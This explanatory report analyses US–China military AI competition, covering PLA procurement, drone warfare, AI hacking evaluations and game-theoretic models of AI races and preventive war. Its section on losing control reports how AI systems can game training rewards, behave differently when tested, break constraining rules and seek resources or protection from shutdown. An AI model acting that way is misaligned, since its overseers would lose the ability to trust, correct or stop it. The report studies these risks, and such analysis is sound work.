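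Many requests concerned the sea, where China worries about American submarines. The PLA wanted software that recognizes submarines from sonar recordings, helps torpedoes home in on their targets and builds three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also asked for maps of ocean noise, temperature and salinity. These maps have civilian uses, but sonar operators need them too, because a submarine is easier to detect when they know how the surrounding water normally sounds. Requests about space included working out satellites' orbits, estimating what they can do and interfering with their communications.

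Other requests were for systems to help commanders make decisions. One was software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others would scan news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political crises. American and Israeli forces also use AI to support decisions, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has an additional motive, which is that its leaders do not trust their own officers' judgment. The PLA also asked for tools to detect other people's deepfakes, and for a deepfake system of its own that could collect material in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos.

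The notices are less useful for judging China's progress. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapon. The researchers had no access to secret contracts and could not tell whether any project worked or reached a unit. Many requests were too vague to classify by purpose, so the researchers did not count them that way and refer only to "many requests". Some notices never mentioned AI, and the researchers inferred that it was involved. They also withheld references to individual notices, which are no longer online, so other scholars cannot easily check their interpretations.

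Still, the study is good evidence of what the PLA wants, much of which would help it get around particular American strengths. It also indicates where the PLA expects to find the technology. In some notices, the PLA asked for chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, or for models from DeepSeek, and many notices seem aimed at firms outside the traditional arms industry. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Communist Party's requests, though he accepts that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of civilian AI.

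### Russia and Ukraine

Russia has no frontier model, but since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has had far more practice with drones than the United States or China. Early in the war, pilots on both sides steered small attack drones by radio, and both sides learned to jam the link in the final seconds of flight. One response was to add a cheap onboard computer that recognizes the target and guides the drone over the last few hundred meters. Another was to steer the drone through a long fiber-optic cable instead of by radio, which needs no AI. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025.

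Both sides needed only small vision models on inexpensive chips for this, nothing close to a frontier model. Building drones by the million and changing the design every few weeks was harder. Hegseth used similar reasoning to argue for the new American command, comparing cheap drones with the English longbows that beat a larger and better-armored French army at Agincourt in 1415.

### Why AI changes hacking first

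AI progress becomes military power faster in cyber operations than in anything else armed forces do. An attacker studies software, looks for a flaw, writes code to exploit it and moves through the network. AI can speed up nearly all of these steps, and the attacker does not have to wait for weapons to be manufactured. Paul Scharre made a similar point in a December 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that logistics limit physical warfare, while software is AI's native environment.

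UK AISI has measured how quickly this ability is growing by building cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate those of real organizations. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended range. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

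The test conditions made the attacks easier. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. In a real company, staff might notice the intruder and disconnect the machines. Even so, at the same price, a government could attempt a thousand such attacks for about $168,000, and many of the targets would be less well protected than this one. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in hacking, as Barry estimated, one could match GPT-6 Astra by about spring 2027, before the Army's first autonomous artillery is due in fiscal 2028.

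Breaking into a network also does not guarantee victory in battle. On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The attack disrupted Ukrainian communications, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and Kyiv did not fall. Such an attack does the most damage when troops are ready to exploit the confusion, and it may work only once, because the victim then repairs the flaw. Defenders can also use the same AI models to find their own flaws first, though one serious flaw left unfixed is enough for an attacker.

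### Does "arms race" fit?

Politicians call almost any competition in military technology an arms race, but political scientists use the term more narrowly. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre starts from the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, mainly because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military budgets normally grow by 4% or 5% a year after inflation. Wallace looked for growth above 10%, and sometimes as high as 25%.

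Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals, but thought the spending was far too small to count as an arms race. By one independent estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In 2025 he told Rodriguez that AI's share was still around 1%. He called the contest an "adoption competition" and said the side whose military culture could best absorb the technology would win.

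The 2027 request would raise AI's share of the budget above Scharre's 1% if Congress approved it. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure is about 3% of the $1.45 trillion request, and adding the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy brings the share to about 3.5%. Including every drone brings it to roughly 7%, but that counts a lot of airframes, fuel and anti-drone guns as AI. Without the reconciliation money, the share would probably stay much closer to 1%.

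Wallace measured growth in the whole military budget, not AI's share of it. The Pentagon's AI request alone grew 31% a year, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is well above Wallace's threshold, but almost any new program grows quickly from a small base. Whether the whole US defense budget exceeds the threshold depends on Congress. The full $1.5 trillion request is 42% larger than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The part that does not rely on reconciliation is $1.15 trillion, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*. That would be an increase of about 9% before inflation, which is high but still below the threshold. China's announced defense budget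 rose by a little over 7% a year from 2022 to 2025. Outside analysts think the true total is larger, but it isn't necessarily growing faster.

It is also unclear how much of the American increase is a response to China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also cites Russia, Iran, North Korea and low stocks of munitions after the year's fighting. The committee calls the bill the largest annual defense investment in American history after inflation, but puts it at only 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average. The CSET study shows the PLA responding to American submarines and satellites, but the United States built those forces over decades, so the PLA's response offers little evidence on whether each country's AI spending is driving up the other's.

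The United States and China were not in an AI arms race in December 2026 by Wallace's definition. American spending could pass the test within a year or two if Congress provides the money, but there is no public sign that Chinese spending will.

The definition may be too narrow for software, though. Wallace had in mind weapons such as battleships, which governments pay for and observers can count. Private companies pay for most AI development, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that they are seeking profit and that the leading ones do not make weapons. Scharre gives this as another reason to reject the label. But private funding also means that a military can gain a great deal while spending very little, as the $168 attacks suggest. CEPA adds that there are so many ways to measure an AI race that people can support any story by choosing the right ones. Scharre thinks military AI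 is dangerous without being an arms race, because a country can still make others less safe by trying to protect itself, a problem known as the security dilemma.

### Is China racing for AGI?

The Chinese government is probably not racing to build AGI, which is what American officials often mean by an AI race. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and that AGI is not their goal (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan 2026). In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese developers are competing to make models cheaper to run, get them into wide use, and build them into physical products such as robots. The government's "AI Plus" plan also aims to spread the technology through the economy, with targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices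 by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Researchers at CNAS are less certain. They compared China's behavior with four interpretations of whether and how hard the country is pursuing AGI, and concluded that a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four described it best.

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, makes it harder to tell whether there is a race, because it can also mean "general-purpose AI", the sort of flexible model that companies already sell. Officials who promote it in a policy document may only want better chatbots. Analysts who count every use of the term as a reference to AGI will see evidence of a secret race in documents that may have nothing to do with one.

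In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, published a full-page article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. They used the English abbreviation "AGI" throughout, which avoids the ambiguity. Hu has held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. The two argued that AGI would speed up science itself as well as improve existing weapons. They warned that it could favor the attacker so strongly that striking first became the best defense. They also doubted that humans could supervise a system more intelligent than themselves, and told readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI.

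The article shows that senior Chinese military thinkers were taking AGI seriously by early 2025, but not that the PLA has a program to build it. It appeared in a discussion column, phrased many of its points as questions, and had no obvious follow-up. Chinese military writing since then has mostly been about practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models.

Some Chinese companies do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's destination. But they lack compute. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American developers had ten to a hundred times as much. This makes Beijing's present priorities hard to interpret, because a government might promote cheap, widely used models either because it thought AGI was unimportant or because it lacked the compute to pursue it. If compute is the reason, China's aims could change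 quickly once it has more chips. The public evidence fits Chan's account better for now, but most of it comes from civilian policy, and outsiders know very little about the PLA's secret plans.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace's definition comes from "Arms Races and Escalation" (1979), a study that seemed to show that arms races are extremely dangerous. It examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes (82%) in which both sides had been arming rapidly beforehand, and in three of the other 71 (4%).

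Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had treated each pair of countries as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his wars. Germany's disputes with Britain, France and Russia in 1914, for example, counted as three cases though they were not independent. Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983, combining such cases and measuring arms buildups differently. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars had no mutual buildup before them.

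Later studies support a position between the two. Susan Sample found that mutual buildups did make escalation more likely before 1945, but that the link largely disappeared among major powers afterwards, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) compared rival countries in years with and without arms races, because earlier studies had looked only at countries already in a dispute and so could not show whether arms races caused disputes in the first place. They found that both disputes and wars were more common during arms races. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) found that the risk was concentrated in rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

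None of this proves that arming causes war, because countries also build up their forces when they already expect to fight. In that case, the arms race is a result of the hostility. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre discusses in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that building up is sometimes sensible even when the rival is sure to respond, because staying weak could invite an attack. Statistics can't easily separate these cases, because we can't observe whether war would still have broken out in 1914 if the navies had been smaller.

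The United States and China have an increasingly long-running rivalry, which this research associates with a higher risk of war, but both have nuclear weapons, which seem to be associated with a lower risk. The evidence on nuclear weapons is limited because few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals have existed. The studies also measured soldiers and military budgets, so they provide little evidence about competition in software, which hardly appears in either. If nuclear weapons are why arms races since 1945 have so seldom ended in great-power war, the past record is reassuring only as long as AI does not weaken nuclear deterrence.

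## Why rivals race when racing harms both

Two governments can end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid because neither can be sure that the other will hold back. This can happen even if each wants only to protect itself and believes that haste makes AI more dangerous. Political scientists described this problem long before modern AI, and researchers have since built mathematical models of how it could unfold between the United States and China. The models differ on whether the two countries could escape the race. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how bad an AI disaster would be and whether one country can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

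### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the classic account of how one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows, but states often can't. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, the British foreign secretary warned that it could allow an invasion of Britain.

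Officials who reason this way can overlook the best outcome. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson of the British army compared three possibilities for railroads near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: only Britain builds one, only Russia builds one, or both do. If both built, Britain would have wasted money but otherwise be no worse off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favored building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

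In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it responds. In the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. People disagree about AI for much the same reason. A government could safely be cautious if falling six months behind meant lost sales and some damaging hacks, but caution would look reckless if falling behind gave a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so.

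Jervis wrote mostly about states that are content with what they have. Reassurance does little to stop a state that wants conquest, as Britain and France learned in the 1930s. The US–China rivalry is partly a security dilemma and partly a conflict of aims. China wants control of Taiwan, and the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". Those disagreements would remain even if each government knew the other's intentions perfectly.

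### Whether AI favors attack, and whether anyone can tell

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when other states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell attack from defense | Most dangerous: arming looks like aggression, and waiting is risky | The dilemma remains, but states can be fairly safe without matching every buildup |
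| Others can tell them apart | Peaceful states can recognize each other, but aggression may still succeed | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Attack can have an advantage in cost or in timing. If a dollar of defense cannot offset a dollar of attack, both sides will keep buying offensive weapons. When striking first brings a large benefit, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned. Leaders act on their beliefs about these advantages, even when they are wrong. In 1914 most European decision makers expected a short war that would reward the attacker, so they hurried to move first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage.

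AI does not clearly favor either attack or defense. Hacking is becoming very cheap, as the $168 attacks suggest, but defenders can use the same models. Timing may be the bigger problem, because a government that knows of a secret flaw has a reason to use it early in a crisis, before the other side repairs it. In Ukraine, drones have made attacking harder, because it is now deadly for either army to gather troops for an advance. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that AI will favor attackers more generally, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, but others doubt it.

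AI is close to the worst case for outsiders trying to tell attack from defense. Jervis's simplest test was mobility, since a tank can invade another country and a fort can't. A model that finds software flaws shows no such visible sign of its purpose. Its owner can use the same list of flaws to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's, because American and Chinese organizations run much of the same software. Repairing a country's own power grid is about as defensive as building a fort, but the search that found the flaws could also support an attack.

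Jervis also thought that distinguishable weapons gave peaceful states some warning, because an aggressor first had to build an invasion force. But a government could turn a civilian AI model to hacking within hours, without any construction that satellites could detect. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. Both governments could then expect to win.

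Nuclear weapons reduce the danger. Jervis argued that they have much the same effect as an advantage for defense. Neither side can block a nuclear attack, but each has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing one. A country with such a force can survive falling behind in many other technologies. The United States and China therefore have more room for caution in AI than the rest of the table suggests, provided they still trust their nuclear forces.

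### A model with two choices

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turned this reasoning into a simple model for RAND, an American research institute. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country is certain to build AGI first and receives a payoff of A, which covers economic, political and military gains. The other receives a smaller payoff, B.

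If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which represents the added danger of misuse, uncontrollable AI, and great-power conflict.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. If both countries hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that races alone can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − c, or 84 − c, while its cautious rival can expect only 36 − c. If both race, each has an even chance again and can expect 60 − c.

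A country whose rival is holding back therefore gains by racing if 84 − c is more than 60, which is true when c is below 24. The general condition is:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first times the difference between first and second prize, which here is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 15 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
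| One races alone | Racer 69, other country 21 | Racer 54, other country 6 |
| Both race | 45 each | 30 each |

When c is 15, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that races gets 69 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 45 instead of 21 if its rival races. So both countries race and get 45 each, although they would each have got 60 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither confessed than if both did.

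When c is 30, a country that races alone gets only 54, so neither wants to race if the other holds back. But racing together is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would get 6 instead of 30. Both would prefer to hold back together, and whether they do depends on what each expects the other to do.

Under the same payoffs, whether a country should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival. Compared with racing, holding back gains it c − 24 if the rival also holds back and loses it 24 if the rival races. Holding back is therefore the better bet only if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than 24/c. A government has to be more than 80% sure of its rival if c is 30, but only more than 24% sure if c is 100. A suspicious government might therefore race even if it considered the danger greater than the prize for racing alone.

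Policy could also change the other numbers. If the second country received 60 instead of 20, perhaps because the leader shared the benefits or copying was easy, the switch point would fall from 24 to 12, and a cost of 15 would make shared restraint stable. Open-weight models and distillation may already be raising the prize for coming second. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country might do better by coming second, which would remove much of the reason to race.

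### What the model leaves out

The model's results are pessimistic largely because it assumes that both countries incur the cost c if either accelerates, even if the cautious country builds AGI first. Slowing down alone therefore lowers a country's chance of winning without making anyone safer. With the same numbers, if the cost arose only when an accelerating country came first, shared restraint would become stable at a cost of 30 instead of 24. At costs above 120, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival, because a 20% chance of building AGI first and avoiding the disaster would be worth more than a better chance of winning.

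Another assumption is that both governments agree on the size of the danger, c. If one put c at 15 and the other at 30, the less worried government would race, and the more worried one would then do best to race too. Trump has called existential danger from AI "a hoax", which corresponds to a very low c.

The model also leaves out companies and third countries, and treats AGI as certain to arrive. It assumes that a second country's acceleration adds nothing to the risk, which seems too optimistic. It also doesn't allow for an accident that causes a public backlash and slows the hasty country down.

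In a longer version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and collect smaller returns in the meantime. This lets each country threaten to race permanently if the other ever does. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, c is 15, and the interim returns are the same on either path. Racing secretly for one round brings the advantage of 24 only if AGI arrives in that round, so it is worth 2.4 on average. It also starts a permanent race that will eventually lower the country's payoff by 15, so even a purely selfish government would hold back.

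The temptation to cheat grows as AGI gets closer. If the chance of arrival rose to 70% per round, a country would gain 16.8 from one round of cheating, more than the 15 it would lose. Restraint would also be harder to sustain if racing brought higher interim profits, which AI companies have good commercial reasons to expect. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating, so Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification.

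### How competition weakens safety

The RAND model treats safety as a choice between two paths. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose any safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

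The teams' enmity also affects their choices. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. At half enmity, it considers such a success midway between a disaster and its own victory. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from the formulas when teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
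|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Knowing more about capabilities can make it more dangerous. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by too little to justify the risk. Once everyone's capability is public, the leader can see exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. At full enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster, while a leader with an advantage of 1 or more takes every precaution.

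If this is right, frequent benchmark comparisons of American and Chinese models could be making the race more dangerous whenever they show a narrow gap. It may also make more sense to count developers than countries, since three American companies and dozens of Chinese developers are competing.

That result and RAND's case for verification concern different kinds of knowledge, though they appear to conflict. An inspector checks whether a rival is keeping a promise, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have made no promises and learn only how close their rivals are. In practice, inspectors could hardly check compliance without also learning how close the rival is, so a verified agreement would have to still appeal to a country that discovered it was slightly behind.

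In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that because prolonged uncertainty is dangerous, faster AGI development could improve strategic stability. Her argument is about relations between states, while the 2013 model is about accidents, so the same policy could make war less likely and an accident more likely.

The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random, gave every team the same enmity and had them choose their final safety levels immediately. In some cases, adding teams can reduce the danger. This can happen when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. In the model, no team considers a disaster worse than a hated rival's victory. This assumption is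 hard to accept if the disaster would kill everyone, and it makes the teams more reckless than many real governments would be.

### Losing control of AI

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing toward AGI or superintelligence. A country could lose the race. Racing could also provoke a war, because AI would leave governments less time to make decisions and make them fear that power was shifting against them, perhaps enough to consider a preventive attack. These two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that people could lose control of AI altogether, because a superintelligent system, unlike a battleship, might pursue its own aims.

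The underlying difficulty is the alignment problem. The behavior that developers reward in training is only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable model may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behavior in training is compatible with many different goals, so it does not prove that a model will behave well elsewhere. Some models can now tell when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would not need to be conscious or hostile to cause great harm. More resources and protection from being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal.

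They think racing makes this more likely because safe AGI takes longer to build than unsafe AGI. A race leaves less time for alignment research and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which keeps outsiders from examining the risks, and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety. If many developers can build a dangerous system, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. The Pentagon took a similar attitude in its January strategy, treating moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

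Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, compare an AI race to the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

The evidence for the danger itself is mixed. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them, citing incidents from 2026, including one reported by UK AISI. These incidents show that current safeguards can fail, but the systems involved were far from superintelligent. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In a review the same year, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk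 or that it posed none.

The evidence that racing weakens safety comes mostly from reasoning and theoretical models, with little direct measurement. Competition can also reward some kinds of safety, since no army wants a drone that ignores orders and customers leave a company whose agents delete their files. But this gives developers a reason to fix only the failures that users notice, and an AI system that behaved well until it had more power would still sell well before then.

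Some people see the danger as a reason to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions, which gives the argument some support. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on China not attacking before the United States wins, and on Washington choosing to use its lead to improve safety. They say the current administration has shown little interest in doing so. The plan could also fail if China responds to an American push by speeding up, because both countries would then take more risks and the United States might never gain a comfortable lead.

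### When countries can sabotage each other

Countries in a race can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND study, models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the basic version of the model, sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated decisions, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the contest less stable.

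The effect of repetition differs from that in the longer model by Abraham and colleagues, where the threat of future punishment can support restraint. Repetition helps only when cheating brings a small gain now and a larger loss later, and an attack that could cripple a rival for years may reverse that balance.

Root's result is also relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for states to deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Deterrence works only if the threat makes sabotage unnecessary, but in Root's basic model both countries carry out the sabotage.

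The outlook improves only in the final version of the model, where Root includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These dangers could make it worthwhile to cooperate against proliferation. Earlier versions leave out this shared danger, which the other models treat as central. The model also treats the United States and China as single actors, without companies that might resist their governments or allies that the sabotage might harm.

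### When a pause serves self-interest

In May 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues) challenged the view that a country could pause work on superintelligence only by sacrificing its own interests. In the paper's model, each of two states chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses works more slowly but avoids all risk of losing control. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

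A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that losing safely is worth nothing, and that both are fairly sure how hard superintelligence is to build. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 82%. It still prefers the shared pause if:

0.5 ≥ 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

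A shared pause is stable when C is at least about 1.6, meaning that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. When C reaches about 8.9, a state does better to pause even if its rival keeps racing. It then has only an 18% chance of winning, but each such win avoids the risk of catastrophe. In the original RAND model, a state that slowed down alone could never reduce the danger, so no value of c was high enough to justify doing so.

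Greater uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier to sustain, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. If uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. They also fall if victory is worth less.

Inequality between the states makes agreement harder. If one state would have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, a shared pause is stable only once C reaches about 3.6, because the trailing state has little chance of winning safely and so less to lose by racing. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races. Roussel and colleagues describe the temptation to sprint as greatest between near-equals, but by their own formulas, equals need less fear of catastrophe to sustain a shared pause. Applied to the United States and China, this would mean that the trailing country, at present probably China,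 needs more persuading to pause.

The argument makes a stronger case that a pause could be rational than that one is likely. Its authors think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and a declaration by 28 countries at Britain's 2023 AI summit. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made winning the race its stated priority. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

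The model also assumes that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, only more slowly and with perfect safety. The result therefore supports careful development more directly than an indefinite ban, though real precautions would never remove all the risk. Each state chooses only once, and the model ends with the first superintelligence, although a losing state might go on to build an unsafe one. The model also leaves out domestic politics, so a president facing an election in two years weighs distant dangers just as a whole nation would.

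Between the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states could end up either both pausing or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Public talk can therefore affect the outcome. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing toward superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that the race is already under way.

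## Fear of permanent defeat and the case for striking first

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Governments consider one when they expect the balance of power to shift against them and think they would do better in a war now than in a few years. AI could make Washington or Beijing fear such a shift if either came to believe that the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

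### Why a promise may not prevent war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out several reasons why they sometimes fail, including the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to stay moderate, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006 and traced several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Fearon doubts that AGI would quickly transform armies.

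Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. The declining state would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.3 chance later, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting and will reject any settlement that offers less. The declining state would then get at most 0.4, so it attacks now.

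War now would give the declining state 0.5 and the rising state 0.3, so both would do better under a permanent split of 0.6 and 0.4. But the rising state would break the agreement as soon as it could get 0.6 by fighting. In general, a declining state has this reason to attack when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the chance falls by 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2.

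The rising state could also try to prevent war by giving up everything in dispute until the balance shifts. In this example, that would work if the period before the shift accounted for more than a sixth of the total value at stake. An AI breakthrough that takes a few months leaves almost no time for such concessions, unlike a shift that takes twenty years.

Nuclear weapons change the result. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.7, fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 to the declining state, which is worse than the 0 it would get by conceding everything.

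However, a government might consider some defeats worse than losing everything in dispute. Being overthrown or destroyed by a stronger rival, for example, might count as −0.5. If waiting would otherwise leave the state with half of the stakes, war becomes the better choice once the government puts the chance of that outcome above 60%. The threshold would be higher if a strike might only delay the rival. These numbers are only illustrative, but a nuclear-armed government would need to be quite sure of a disastrous defeat before a preventive war made sense, even on its own terms.

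### Could AI give one country a permanent lead?

Such a defeat would require the rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe this advantage as a position of strength that even nuclear-armed countries could not seriously resist.

The fear of permanent defeat already influences policy. According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the belief spread among American officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give permanent dominance to whoever built it first. This belief turned competition with China into a race the United States had to win, and the Biden administration concentrated on slowing China by restricting its access to chips.

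Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a decisive advantage is plausible. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than anyone else, and this speed would matter more than any particular weapon. It might even find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. The most likely path is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out all AI research without people. A lead of a few months could then become enormous. Suppose automated research moved ten times as fast, and an American company automated its research seven months before a Chinese one. By the time the Chinese company did the same, the American company would have made 70 months of progress at the old pace, or almost six years.

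Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons for doubt. AI may continue to improve without a sudden jump, as it did from 2022 to 2025. China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Each country could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate, whatever the other's AI could do. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all or would mainly give destructive abilities to more actors. If those abilities spread, no single country would dominate.

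RAND's Michael Mazarr also predicts, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that superintelligence will come through many small steps and will be much stronger in some fields than in others. Biology and military strategy depend on so many interacting causes that even a hugely intelligent system might gain little there at first. Other advances would take years to test and manufacture. On this view, no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate.

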